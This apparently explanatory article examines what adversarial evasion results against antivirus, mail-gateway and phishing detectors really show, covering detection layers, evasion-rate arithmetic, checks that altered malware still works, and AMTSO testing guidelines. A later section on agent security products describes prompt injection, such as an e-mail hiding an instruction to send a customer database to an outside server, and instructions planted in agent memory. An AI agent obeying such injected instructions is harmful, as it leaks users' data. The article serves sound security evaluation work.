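# What counts as demonstrated harm when AI security detectors are tested with adversarial samples

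## AI security detectors and the samples made to evade them

An AI security detector is a model, or a product containing several models, that labels a file, web page, message or activity as malicious or benign. Antivirus programs, mail services, browsers that warn about phishing pages, and systems that monitor network traffic for intruders all contain such detectors. Developers built most of them with machine learning, training them on large collections of labelled examples instead of writing every rule by hand.

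Malware is software designed to harm a device or its user, for instance by stealing passwords. Malware writers have long changed their files to get past antivirus programs. For about a decade, researchers have used algorithms to do the same, altering a malicious file until a detector labels it benign and publishing the result as a security problem. How much such a result proves depends on where the detector sits in a product and what else would have to fail before anyone was harmed.

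### From the inbox to the running program

Suppose a criminal e-mails an office worker an invoice in the form of a Word document containing a script. If the worker opens the document and lets the script run, it downloads a second file, a program that steals passwords. Several layers of protection could stop this, and each checks something different.

The message first reaches the mail gateway, the servers that deliver or block it. They have access to the sender, text, links and attachment, but not to the worker's computer. The checks Microsoft lists for its own gateway include sender authentication, several antivirus engines, blocks on certain file types, attachment reputation and machine-learning models. Microsoft can also remove a message from the mailbox after delivery.

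Gmail scans attachments for malware in stages because the most thorough scanners are too slow to run on every file. In February 2020 it handled more than 300 billion attachments a week, according to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that Gmail first does a quick scan for signatures of known malware, then identifies the file's type, then runs a scanner that specialises in that type.

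A gateway can also run the attachment in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment, before the recipient gets it. Microsoft says its version typically finishes within 15 minutes. Gmail's looks for attempts to modify system files, connections to suspicious servers, and malware downloads such as the one the invoice would attempt. But according to Google's *Gmail Security Sandbox overview*, the feature comes only with certain business editions and is off until an administrator turns it on.

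Password-protected attachments are a known gap because a gateway without the password cannot read or run the contents. In July 2022, Microsoft's service delivered such files unexamined and without a warning, according to documentation quoted in a Microsoft forum post, *Safe attachments and encrypted or password protected attachments* (Dan_Snape, 2022). In 2026, Microsoft announced a setting, off by default, that quarantines them (*MDO Encrypted email attachment protection*, 2026).

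If the invoice gets through, the antivirus program on the worker's computer examines it. The program's static layer classifies a file without running it. Kaspersky's undated white paper *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* lists the information such a layer can use, including the file's structure, descriptions of its code, statistics about its bytes, the text strings inside it, and the results of briefly emulating the code. Microsoft puts a set of lightweight models on the computer, with separate ones for Windows programs, Office macros, PDF files and other types that attackers favour, and these classify a file within milliseconds. In the invoice example, the static layer has two chances to catch the attack, first when it examines the document and again when it examines the downloaded program. It cannot examine the program at the first stage because the program is still on the criminal's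 server.

When the local checks reach no clear verdict, the product queries the vendor's servers, known as the cloud layer. According to Microsoft, its product first sends only metadata: the file's fingerprints, size and signer, the address it came from, and the process that started it. The servers can compare this metadata with reports from a very large number of other machines. If the comparison is inconclusive, they can request a copy of the file. By default, the product sends program files automatically but asks the user before sending files likely to contain personal data, so it would upload the password stealer without asking but might ask before uploading the invoice. Depending on the configuration, the computer either blocks the file until the answer arrives or opens it while the analysis runs.

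Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a file from a February 2018 outbreak of Emotet, a widespread malware family. At least nine cloud models identified the file, and the servers instructed the computer to block it. Less than a minute after first encountering the file, the product had also uploaded a copy, and slower models then analysed its full content and its behaviour in a sandbox. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reports that, at the time, the computer classified the vast majority of files by itself and used the cloud only in rare cases. Those cases include new and unusual malware, however, and a freshly altered file is new. This is one reason why a test without an internet connection can give a different result from a test with one.

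Once a program starts, the behavioural layer judges it by what it does. The layer tracks the processes the program launches and the order of their actions. It can also inspect the running program's memory, where disguised code has often been unpacked, and read a script when an application submits it for execution. Around 2020, the behaviour engine in Microsoft's antivirus client watched for more than 500 attack techniques, and a match could prompt further analysis by models in the cloud. Behaviour is better evidence than anything in the file's bytes, but it is available only after the program starts running, so a password stealer may have sent out some passwords before the layer recognises it.

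Changing a file's bytes but not its actions therefore does not, by itself, hide those actions from the behavioural layer. Most research on adversarial malware is about changes of this kind.

### Machine learning and the price of a false alarm

Vendors put machine learning in the static layer because people could no longer write the rules fast enough. Early antivirus programs used a database of fingerprints, which analysts made by picking out distinctive sequences of bytes. Criminals responded with servers that keep producing slightly different versions of a file, so that existing fingerprints miss the new ones. In 2020 Google found that 63% of the malicious documents it blocked in Gmail differed from one day to the next. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before.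 A trained model can recognise a new variant before the file has run, by features it shares with older ones. But the model detects less as both malware and ordinary software change. Kaspersky's white paper shows the detection rate of a simple test model falling month by month after training.

A model of this sort usually produces a score, and the vendor picks the threshold above which the product treats a file as malware. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files. An error rate of a few in a thousand would be excellent in most uses of machine learning, but it is far too high for an antivirus program, because the program acts automatically and there are so many harmless files. Kaspersky says even one false alarm per million harmless files could cause serious trouble, and gives the removal of an operating-system driver as an example of what a mistake can do.

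An experiment that Kaspersky ran around 2021 shows how much malware a detector can miss because of this caution. Its researchers built a neural network similar to the one in their product and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. They set the threshold at one false alarm per 100,000 benign files. At that setting, the network detected about 60% of the malware in the test collection and missed the rest, before anyone had tried to evade it. A vendor can accept this miss rate because the product doesn't rely on the static model alone, and the full product caught files that the network missed.

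The strict threshold also makes evasion easier. An altered file evades detection if its score falls just below the threshold, even if the model still scores it as likely to be malicious, and some files start out only slightly above the threshold. The same model and altered files would give a higher evasion rate at a strict threshold than at a loose one, so the rate means little unless the researchers also state how many false alarms they allowed.

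### What makes a sample adversarial

An adversarial sample is a malicious item that someone has altered so that a detector labels it benign. Malware researchers took the idea from work on images, where a faint layer of noise can make a model mistake a panda for a gibbon. The definition works well enough for malware, but the rules about which alterations count for images do not carry over.

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why changes to an adversarial image have to be small. The image counts as an adversarial sample only if a person would still give it the original label, and a person often sees it at the same time as the machine, so heavy noise would give the attack away. Neither reason applies to malware, because whether a file is malicious depends on what it does, not on how a person would label it. An attacker can rewrite a thousand bytes in a comment that the computer skips, and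 the file will be just as dangerous.

In another respect malware is much less forgiving. Change one pixel of a photograph and it is still a photograph, whereas one wrong byte in a program can stop it from starting. Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, put the requirement in a formula. Let x be the original file and t(x) the altered one, and let δ measure the difference in what the two files do. The search looks for an alteration t that makes the detector answer "benign", subject to

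δ(x, t(x)) = 0.

This condition does not limit how many bytes may change. In practice, researchers make only changes that should not break the program, such as adding a section it never uses. They have to run the altered file to check that it still works, and not all of them do.

Many papers report how few bytes they changed. Song and colleagues keep their changes small because that shows which change fooled the detector and lowers the risk of breaking the file. Nasr and colleagues treat the number of bytes as a rough measure of how hard the attack is. These counts can mislead if they are compared with the size of the whole file. By changing 13 bytes, Nasr and colleagues fooled Gmail's file-type model on 90% of the files they altered in several common formats. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, so 13 bytes are nearly 1% of its input, even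 though they are a tiny fraction of a file of several megabytes.

Researchers also differ in how much they know about the detector they attack. With white-box access, they have the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes to a sample will lower the detector's score. With black-box access, they know nothing about the model's internals, so they usually submit a limited number of samples and learn from the score or label it returns.

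### The evasion rate

The usual measure of success is the evasion rate, the share of originally detected samples that escape detection after alteration:

R = N_evading / N_originally detected

If 1,000 malicious files followed the proportions in Kaspersky's experiment, in which the researchers had white-box access, the detector would catch 600 of them unaltered. After the researchers altered those 600, 534 would pass as benign, for an evasion rate of 534/600, or 89%.

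The evasion rate's denominator leaves out the 400 files that the detector missed from the start. If they are included, 934 of the 1,000 files now get past this detector, compared with 400 before any were altered, but neither figure is the evasion rate. A criminal who only wanted to get past this one model could send one of those 400 files unaltered. Nasr and colleagues repeat an old argument that adversarial attacks are rarely the easiest way to reach an attacker's goal. They describe it as the most common explanation for why criminals have so seldom used gradient-based attacks, which rely on calculations from a model's internals, against real products.

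The numerator also has gaps. It counts benign labels, so a file that the alteration has broken still counts as a success if the detector labels it benign. In Kaspersky's experiment, the algorithm altered the list of features that the network receives, within limits meant to keep a matching file possible, so the 89% does not measure how many working programs would have resulted. The formula also leaves out how many attempts each success took, how long it lasted before the vendor retrained the model, and the other layers of defense the file would have met before reaching the office worker.

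Kaspersky believed that confusing the model would not by itself make its products miss the malware, because other components also examine the file. That is plausible, but it is the vendor's claim, and the experiment did not measure it. Other evidence suggests that evading one component can be enough. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, got an altered malicious PDF delivered through Gmail to their own account. The conditions were favourable, because popular antivirus scanners already missed the file and they had removed its extension. Google has since deployed a defence.

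Most published results come with less context than either of these. Song and colleagues, in work first published in 2020, started from 5,000 malicious Windows programs and had only black-box access. They reported evasion rates of 74% to 97% against two machine-learning models and 32% to 48% against commercial antivirus engines, whose static classifiers were the target. Later papers have reported similarly high rates. Is a high evasion rate evidence that anyone is at risk?

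## What it takes to show harm

A high evasion rate alone shows only that a detector mislabels altered files. Whether anyone is at risk depends on what those files could then do. Researchers who write that they "bypassed" an antivirus product may mean that a model's score fell below a threshold, or that a computer lost its data. They can make five claims of increasing strength, and each needs its own evidence.

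| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a wrong label | The model's output before and after the alteration, with the threshold and the false-alarm rate | Whether any working file corresponds to the altered input |
| A functional sample passes one layer | One and the same file that evades the layer and, when run, still carries out its malicious purpose | Whether the other layers would stop it |
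| A functional sample passes the whole product | A run on a machine with the product installed and all its layers active | Whether the attack achieves anything |
| The sample damages a test machine | A comparison of the machine before and after, or dummy data arriving at a server the tester controls | Whether criminals would use the attack, and how often |
| People suffer damage | Actual losses, and an investigation that traces them to the altered sample | How common such losses are |

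A functional sample is an altered sample that still carries out its malicious purpose. To show harm, the same sample must also evade the detector. Suppose half of the altered files in a study still work and 40% evade the detector. The share that does both could be anything from zero to 40%, because the files that evade may be the broken ones. If 95% of the files worked, the share would be between 35% and 40%. Researchers can find the actual share by running the files that evaded the detector to see how many still work.

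A sample that evades one model or layer while the rest of the product is absent or switched off demonstrates component-level evasion. A claim about the whole product needs a different test. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus vendors and testing laboratories, adopted guidance on this in 2010. AMTSO's *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016) recommend that testers install the product with its most common settings, avoid interfering with its internet connection, and deliver each threat by its natural route, so that a threat that spreads by e-mail arrives as an e-mail. The tester judges the product by whether it protected the user. AMTSO advises against relying on separate measurements of features such as file scanning and web filtering and adding up the results, because features often work together to stop a threat and separate measurements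 cannot show that interaction.

Nasr and colleagues got a malicious PDF past a whole product, Gmail's mail gateway, though under favourable conditions. Delivery to an inbox doesn't show what the file would have done on the recipient's computer. Even a program that runs there without interference may achieve nothing, for instance because the server it reports to no longer exists.

To show that the alteration caused the damage, a tester needs two comparisons. Running the attack without the detector confirms that it would otherwise succeed. Running the unaltered sample with the detector on confirms that the detector would have stopped it. If the detector misses the unaltered sample too, as Kaspersky's test network did with about 40% of malware around 2021, the tester has found a gap in protection but has not shown that the alteration caused it.

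Laboratory tests cannot show that people were harmed, because responsible testers use dummy data and have no real victims. That evidence has to come from investigations of actual incidents, where the cause of the harm is harder to establish. For example, a criminal may have used an adversarial file but got in only because an administrator had switched the detector off.

### Vulnerability, feasibility, risk and harm

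A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. An attack is feasible if a given attacker has the access, skill and money to use that weakness. Risk combines the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do, and harm is a loss that somebody suffers. A detector can be vulnerable for years without anyone being harmed. People also lose a great deal to malware that no algorithm has altered.

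Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, define the exposure to risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. They use this to work out when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that is hard to fool with adversarial samples but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of all its inputs that are attacks. If an error that an attacker causes costs no more than any other error, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model breaks even when it gives up

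z = A × p

in accuracy. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. A company that would lose more accuracy than that should keep the ordinary model.

Raff and colleagues pessimistically assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, which is an evasion rate of 100%. Even then, the decision depends on how often attackers try and what each success costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point in their equation rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points.

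They also sort attacks by feasibility. An attack is "realistic" if an attacker could reasonably expect it to succeed, "unrealistic" if it is unlikely to occur unless the defender is negligent, and "solvable" if it would work but the defender has effective countermeasures that don't require a robust model. They conclude that most companies should not build robust models, partly because they found few real attacks on record. That is reasonable evidence for many businesses, but it is weaker for malware detectors, because everything malicious that reaches them comes from an adversary and because victims are less likely to record an attack that no detector flagged.

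### The chance of harm per attempt

For harm to occur, several things have to go wrong in the same attempt. Let an attempt begin when an altered file reaches a computer whose user is willing to open it. Write W for "the sample works", S, B and C for "it passes the static, behavioural and cloud layers", and D for "it does damage". Then

P(harm) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(B | W, S) × P(C | W, S, B) × P(D | W, S, B, C).

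The vertical bar means "given that", so P(B | W, S) is the chance that a working sample that has passed the static layer also passes the behavioural layer. The formula holds whatever order the product applies its layers in, as long as each factor is conditional on the earlier ones.

Here is an invented example. Of 1,000 altered files, 95% still work. The static layer passes 40% of them, the behavioural layer passes 50% of what remains, and the cloud layer 10%. Of the files that get through everything, 80% do damage:

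0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.0152, or about 1.5%.

Of 1,000 files, 950 work. Of those, 380 pass the static layer, 190 then pass the behavioural layer, 19 pass the cloud layer and about 15 do damage. If the static layer also labels 40% of the 50 broken files benign, the evasion rate in a paper about that layer alone would be 40% (400 of 1,000 files), although only about 15 files do damage.

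The 40% is still an upper bound on the chance of harm per attempt with these files, because harm requires every step to succeed and so cannot be more likely than any single step. A researcher who has tested only the static layer would need to measure the other layers to narrow the range between zero and 40%.

Those measurements have to use the files that got past the earlier steps. Multiplying rates from separate tests gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, and they may not, since models that one vendor trained on similar data can miss the same files. Suppose the cloud layer in the example misses 10% of altered files in general but 60% of those that have passed both local layers. The chance of harm is then 9.1%, six times the first estimate. Interaction between layers can also improve detection, as when a file is sent to the cloud because the local result was unclear.

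### Repeated attempts

A chance of 1.5% per attempt sounds small, but attackers rarely stop at one. If 100 attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0152)^100 ≈ 0.78, or about 78%.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, which isn't true for a product with a cloud layer, because a file that one customer receives can change the verdict for all the others. AMTSO noted in its whole-product guidelines that cloud-based products may be able to block all but the first few sightings of a threat. If the vendor in the example recognises the attack after five attempts and blocks everything that follows, the chance of at least one success falls from 78% to about 7%. If recognition takes ten attempts, the chance is about 14%. How quickly the vendor recognises an attack can therefore matter more than the evasion rate, and a test that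 tries each file once will not measure that speed. AMTSO recommends that testers track detection over the whole period of an attack, partly because products can also lose detections over time.

If a sample passes every layer without raising suspicion, the vendor may learn nothing from it until a victim complains.

Independence also fails when the attempts are too similar. If an attacker sends one file to 100 computers with identical settings, and the outcome depends only on the file, then either all 100 attempts succeed or none does. The average number of damaged computers is still about 1.5, but the chance of at least one success is only 1.5%, the same as for a single attempt. An attacker with a private copy of the product could improve those odds by testing files on it first and discarding the failures, provided the copy behaves like the victim's product.

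### The baseline run as a condition of a valid test

AMTSO includes the baseline run in its guidance for a newer kind of product, software that protects AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model can read documents, use tools and take actions on a user's behalf. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions for the model in content the agent reads, such as a web page or e-mail. AMTSO released its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) as a draft dated 18 June, invited public comments until 20 July and planned to make any necessary changes afterwards. It adopted the guidelines on 2 September, according to its *Documents* page, so the final wording may differ from the draft's.

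Under the draft, a test case normally counts as valid only if the attack can do its harm in the same set-up with the security product removed, switched off or set not to act. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in an e-mail telling an agent to send a customer database to an outside server. Even without a security product, the attack may fail because the AI model refuses, the server is unreachable, or the tool for sending data no longer works. If the attack cannot do anything unsafe in that set-up, AMTSO says testers should not count it as a missed detection, but they may keep it as a harmless control case.

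The draft also accepts a safe imitation of a real criminal's server, as long as the tester can verify that the unsafe outcome occurred. Where feasible, testers should repeat the baseline run after the main test, because a model update or a change in a tool could have disabled the attack during the test. Harmless tasks need a baseline too, because if the agent cannot complete an ordinary task without the product, a failure with the product installed is not evidence of a false alarm.

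AI models do not always respond the same way to the same input, so one baseline run may not be enough. For example, if an attack succeeds in 60 of 100 runs without the product and in 30 of 100 with it, the product has roughly halved the number of successful attacks. A vendor could advertise that 70% of the attacks failed, but about 40% would have failed without the product. AMTSO asks testers to report the spread of outcomes over repeated runs when this variation affects the result.

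Under the same rule, a broken file that a malware detector labels benign would no longer count as an evasion.

### Six possible outcomes

Once a case is valid, the tester has to decide what happened when the product was active. The draft has six categories for this, which are easiest to see in the example of the agent and the customer database.

An attack is *prevented* if the product blocks the outgoing transfer, even if it failed to detect the malicious e-mail earlier, because AMTSO accepts effective protection at any point before the harm. The attack is *detected but not prevented* if the product raises an alert but the data still leave. The outcome is a *model refusal* if the AI model itself declines to follow the instruction and the product had no demonstrable part in that. It is *model recognition* if the model's output describes the e-mail as suspicious, but the product takes no action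 and nothing blocks the transfer. The attack is *missed* if the data leave and the product neither detected nor prevented it. The result is *inconclusive* if the tester cannot tell what happened, for example because the logs are incomplete or inconsistent.

These categories record both whether harm occurred and what stopped it. A model refusal does not count in the product's favour, even though the user is unharmed. A claim about harm should count the attacks that were missed, those the product detected but did not prevent, and those the model only recognised. A reader who is choosing a product needs the categories kept separate, because protection that comes from the model may disappear when the customer changes models.

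Test results also need to include inconclusive runs. If a product prevents 60 of 100 attacks and misses 20, with 20 inconclusive, the true number of misses could be from 20 to 40. Leaving out the inconclusive runs would give a single miss rate of 25% (20 of 80), which is more exact than the evidence allows.

AMTSO prefers evidence the tester can observe over the vendor's account. For example, a test server can show whether the data arrived, regardless of what the product's log contains. The draft also requires testers to state whether a result concerns one stage of an attack or the full chain. Getting a malicious e-mail past a prompt-injection detector is a result about one stage, like getting a file past the static layer of an antivirus program.

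### Cases that strain the definitions

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. Suppose the product raises an alert when half the files are already encrypted. If the ransomware goes on to encrypt the rest, the outcome is clearly "detected but not prevented". If the product stops it there, the category is less obvious, because the draft's definition of "prevented" includes attacks that the product "materially disrupted".

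The 2010 guidelines allow two definitions of success. A tester may require that the malware never executes, or that the product returns the machine to its earlier state. A product that lets ransomware run but then recovers every file fails under the first definition and succeeds under the second. AMTSO asks testers to define success clearly and to apply the same definition to every product. For ransomware, it would be more informative to also report how many files the program encrypted, how many the product recovered, and how many were lost in the baseline run. Restoring the machine cannot undo the theft of data. AMTSO gives the example of a program that records keystrokes and has already sent private data to a server. For AI agents, AMTSO does not count a detection as prevention if the sensitive data have already been sent out.

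A dormant implant is a program that stays inactive on a machine until later. It can get past every layer of a security product without damaging anything, so a tester who stops there has shown that the sample evades the product but not that it does damage. With agents, the equivalent is an instruction that an attacker plants in the agent's memory for a later task to activate. The draft tells testers to confirm both that the instruction was stored and that it later took effect. Yet the draft also lists persistence, the attacker's continued presence in a system, as a type of harm. There is a case for this, since a company that finds an implant has to pay for the cleanup even if the implant never activated.

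A tester can settle whether the implant works by activating it in the laboratory, but the product must keep what it learned in the meantime. If the tester resets the product between planting and activation, the product can't connect the two events. For delayed attacks that involve an agent's tools, AMTSO wants the report to mention such a reset.

The outcome can also depend on what the user does. Suppose the product displays a warning, the user dismisses it and the attack succeeds. In the draft, a request for the user's approval counts as prevention, but under its table of outcomes this attack was detected and not prevented, because the harmful action went ahead. The table's classification better reflects what happened to the user.

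A laboratory test may have no real user, so the tester has to decide how an imaginary one behaves. AMTSO lists several options, including always choosing the safest action, allowing everything, pressing Enter, and following a survey of what people do. A product that warns about every file would stop every attack if the user always blocks and none if the user always allows, so a result based on either extreme reflects the assumption as much as the product. If a survey found that 30% of people clicked through a particular warning, the tester could include 0.30 as another factor in the chain. AMTSO wants reports on agent products to separate automatic blocking from protection that depends on the user, and to describe whether the warning gives a reasonable person enough information to decide.

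The hardest case to account for is a harmless file that an attacker has made to look malicious so that the product removes it. If the operating system needs the file, the damage could be serious. But the file is not an adversarial sample in the usual sense of a malicious item that passes as benign. It also reverses the usual result of the baseline run, because without the product the file stays in place and nothing bad happens. A strict application of AMTSO's validity rule would therefore exclude the case, even though the attacker has used the product to cause real harm.

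The rule makes sense for attacks that a product is supposed to stop. For an attack that works through the product, the tester needs to show that damage occurs when the product is active and not when it is absent. AMTSO's draft requires false-alarm tests, reported separately, but its examples are legitimate tasks that resemble risky ones, such as an authorised bulk export of data. An attacker who provokes false alarms on purpose would look for the file whose removal would do the most damage, and a false-alarm rate averaged over ordinary files would be a poor measure of that damage. The tester would have to record which file the product removed, what stopped working, and how long it took to restore the file.

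## Does the altered sample still work?

Any claim of harm beyond a wrong label requires that the altered sample still works, and altering a program can easily break it. A Windows program starts with a header that lists its sections, the blocks of code and data that Windows loads into memory. If a tool adds a section without checking that the list has room for another entry, it can overwrite part of the program. Adding data at the end of the file is safer, but *Shallow Security* (Oliveira, Grégio and colleagues, 2019) reports that some remote-access trojans, programs that give an attacker control of a machine, did not work well with data appended.

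The evasion rate counts broken files too, so a tool that overwrote every malicious file with zeros could reach nearly 100% without producing anything an attacker could use. A search algorithm that uses only the detector's output has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it will keep an alteration that evades the detector by destroying the malicious code.

### From a list of features to a working file

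Some studies never produce a file that can be run. Many detectors first convert a file into features, a list of numbers that describe properties such as its size, its sections and the system functions it calls. Researchers can alter that list directly, as Kaspersky researchers did in the experiment with the 89% evasion rate. An attacker would still have to build a working program with the altered features, which may be impossible.

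Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this gap with an equation. Let z be the original file, x its features, and δ a change to the features that fools the detector. T is the alteration of the actual file, and φ converts a file into features. Then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

The last term, η, stands for side effects, the extra changes the attacker must make to keep the file valid. For example, a new call to a system function needs valid inputs and the code it depends on. These changes can raise or lower the detector's score, and for programs the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. So the finished file may not fool the detector even though x + δ did.

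Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the features fools the detector, no real file will either. But a change to the features that fools the detector doesn't guarantee that a real file can do the same. That would require an attacker to be able to alter files to produce any permitted change to the features exactly, which is realistic for images, where each pixel can be set independently, but rarely for programs. A success rate measured on features is therefore at best an upper limit on the rate for real files, and only if the algorithm found every change that would have worked.

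### Four conditions for a realistic attack

To make attacks on real files comparable, Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to specify four things. *Available transformations* are the alterations the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing any. *Preserved semantics* are the aspects of the file's behaviour that must stay the same. *Plausibility* means that the altered file looks genuine to a person who inspects it. *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the alteration survives automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs. In symbols, the attacker looks for an available alteration T that makes the detector answer "benign", subject to

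b(T(z)) = b(z) in every behaviour test,
π(T(z)) = 1 for every plausibility check π,
A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A,

where b is the behaviour that a test records.

The first of these lines is a practical version of Song and colleagues' condition δ(x, t(x)) = 0, where δ is the difference in behavior between the original file x and the altered file t(x). No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues call two programs equivalent if they pass the same set of tests. Programs that meet this definition may still differ in ways the tests don't cover.

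The earlier attacks reviewed varied widely in how they tested whether the altered sample still worked. One study appended redundant bytes to Windows programs and relied on the argument that this does not change the malicious code. Another ran altered PDF files in a sandbox to see whether the malicious network activity still took place. A third used a much stricter test, comparing the sequence of system calls a program made and their return values before and after the alteration.

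In their own attack on Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted code from benign apps behind conditions that are never true, so the new code could not run. They then installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a software imitation of a phone. They call this a "smoke test" because it cannot explore every path through an app. It would reveal an app that crashes at the start, but might not reveal one that had stopped stealing messages. Most of the assurance that the altered apps still work comes from the design of the alteration, which keeps the inserted code from running.

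Robustness to preprocessing affects whether an evasion would also work against a real product. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack for only adding entries to the file where an app declares its permissions, since a defender could detect and discard permissions the app never uses. For malware, plausibility matters less than the other conditions, at least for harm to ordinary users, who do not read a program's code. It matters more when an analyst examines the file, and it is essential for phishing pages.

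### Running both files

The usual way to check whether an altered program still works is to run it and the original in a sandbox and compare what they do. Song and colleagues used Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox. They first ran the unaltered files and kept only those that showed malicious behaviour. Otherwise, an original that did nothing in the sandbox would match an altered file that did nothing because it was broken.

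The sandbox can record the files a program creates, the processes it starts and the addresses it contacts. After altering a file, the researchers ran the new version and compared its behaviour signatures (short descriptions of suspicious actions) with those of the original. If the behaviour had changed, their system rejected the altered version and put the original back in the queue for another attempt.

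Running altered files to check that they still work takes time. In *Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021) say that one of the main drawbacks of earlier attacks is that they might need a sandbox run at every step of the search. Checking only the finished samples takes less time, but many researchers did not do even that. In a table of 19 attacks on Windows malware detectors from 2017 to 2019, Song and colleagues list only two for which researchers verified that the altered files still worked.

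Five of the other 17 studies did not alter real files, so they had nothing to run. The remaining 12 produced altered files but did not check that they still worked. The files may have worked, since some of these studies only appended data, but a reader cannot tell what share of the reported evasions involved working malware. The table covers only Windows malware and is now several years old, so it describes the early literature rather than current practice.

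### How many files survive an alteration

Around 2021, Song and colleagues measured how often alterations break programs. They applied one alteration at a time to 50 malicious files and compared each variant's behaviour with the original's. They tested both Gym-Malware, an earlier research toolkit, and their own rewritten tools. The table shows how many variants kept the original's behaviour.

| Alteration | Earlier toolkit | Rewritten tools |
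|---|---|---|
| Add data at the end of the file | 45 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Add a section | 11 of 47 | 39 of 42 |
| Rename a section | 11 of 47 | 42 of 43 |
| Change the checksum | 9 of 48 | 32 of 33 |
| All seven alterations tested | 93 of 253 (37%) | 217 of 225 (96%) |

The toolkits produced different numbers of variants, so their results are not exactly comparable. But even if the rewritten tools had produced 28 more variants and all of those had failed, 86% of their variants would still have worked.

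Song and colleagues blame much of the damage on the software library that the earlier toolkit used to write the altered program back to a file. The library made unrequested changes, some of which broke the program. Adding a section and renaming one are quite different alterations, yet exactly 11 of 47 variants still worked after each, which fits this explanation.

Suppose researchers used the earlier toolkit on 1,000 detected files and reported an evasion rate of 60% without running any of them. If the 600 evading files worked as often as the average variant in the table, only about 221 would work, and the evasion rate counting only working malware would be 22%. With the rewritten tools, it would be 58%.

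This conversion is unreliable because the table gives rates for single alterations, and a finished sample may contain several. If three alterations each had an independent 37% chance of leaving the program intact, only 5% of finished samples, or about 30 of the 600, would work. But if all the damage came from writing the file back, a program that survived this once might survive it every time, and the share would stay near 37% regardless of the number of alterations.

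The number of working samples also depends on which alterations produced the evasions. Song and colleagues found that appending data was the most important alteration against the two machine-learning models they tested. If all 600 evasions in the example came from appended data, the earlier toolkit's survival rate of 45 in 48 would apply, and about 560 of the files would work. The same table is therefore consistent with anywhere from about 30 to about 560 working samples.

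### When the check is wrong

A sandbox comparison can also give the wrong answer, as participants in a 2019 contest discovered. The security company Endgame provided three open-source detection models, and the testing laboratory MRG Effitas built the submission platform. Participants altered 50 malicious Windows programs to evade the models and earned one point for each model that a file evaded. An altered program counted only if it produced the same indicators of compromise in a sandbox as the original, meaning traces of an attack such as files the program creates or servers it contacts.

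MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered for the contest and 11 evaded at least one model. During the first three weeks, the platform marked some valid samples as invalid and some invalid samples as valid. Some participants thought they had the maximum score and learned days later that it was a system error. MRG Effitas made around 60 changes to the code before the platform more or less worked. The company does not say how many of the errors came from the sandbox comparison and how many from the surrounding software, so the contest provides no error rate for sandbox checks in general.

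Oliveira and colleagues, who came second in the contest, also built versions that would download the malicious part from the internet, but did not submit them because the contest's sandboxes had no network connection. Such a program could work on a connected computer and still fail the check.

Their entries placed the original malware inside a new program that started it. The altered sample therefore had to create an extra file and an extra process, so a check that required identical records would have rejected it. Looking only for the original's indicators avoids this mistake but is also more likely to accept a sample that has lost part of its function.

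The effect of such errors depends on how many samples really work. Let w be the share that work, s the chance that the check accepts a working sample, and f the chance that it accepts a broken one. The share the check accepts is

m = s × w + f × (1 − w).

Suppose s is 90% and f is 10%. If 40% of the samples work, the check accepts 42%, close to the true share because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If only 5% work, it accepts 14%, almost three times the true share. Wrongly accepted samples therefore inflate the result most when an alteration tool breaks nearly every sample.

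Testers can estimate both error rates by running the unaltered originals again, to see how often a working program fails to match its own earlier record, and by running deliberately disabled copies, to see how often the check accepts a broken one. The repeat runs are needed because malware doesn't always behave the same way twice. It may use random file names, wait for a certain time or receive different instructions from its server. If originals matched their own records only 95% of the time, a match rate of 96% for altered files would be no evidence of damage. For the same reason, some of the eight variants that failed with Song and colleagues' rewritten tools may have been intact.

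Some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is in a sandbox. If only the altered file stays inactive, the check wrongly classifies it as broken. Song and colleagues selected originals that were active in the sandbox, which ensures that there is behavior to compare, but the result then applies only to malware that is active there.

Even if the original and altered programs both run and produce matching records, they may not do equal damage. Song and colleagues sent all network traffic to simulated servers, a sensible precaution. A password stealer could contact such a server exactly as before even if the alteration had corrupted the passwords it sent, so the tester would have to inspect the data that arrived. With ransomware, the direct evidence is the state of the victim's files, which Song and colleagues examined in a separate, smaller test.

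### Phishing pages have to fool people

A phishing page works by persuading a visitor to enter a password or other private data, so testing whether an altered page still works requires a study with people. Alterations can easily spoil the deception. *PhishLang* (2024) warns that researchers who change a page's features without realistic constraints may produce pages that nobody could build or that have visible layout faults.

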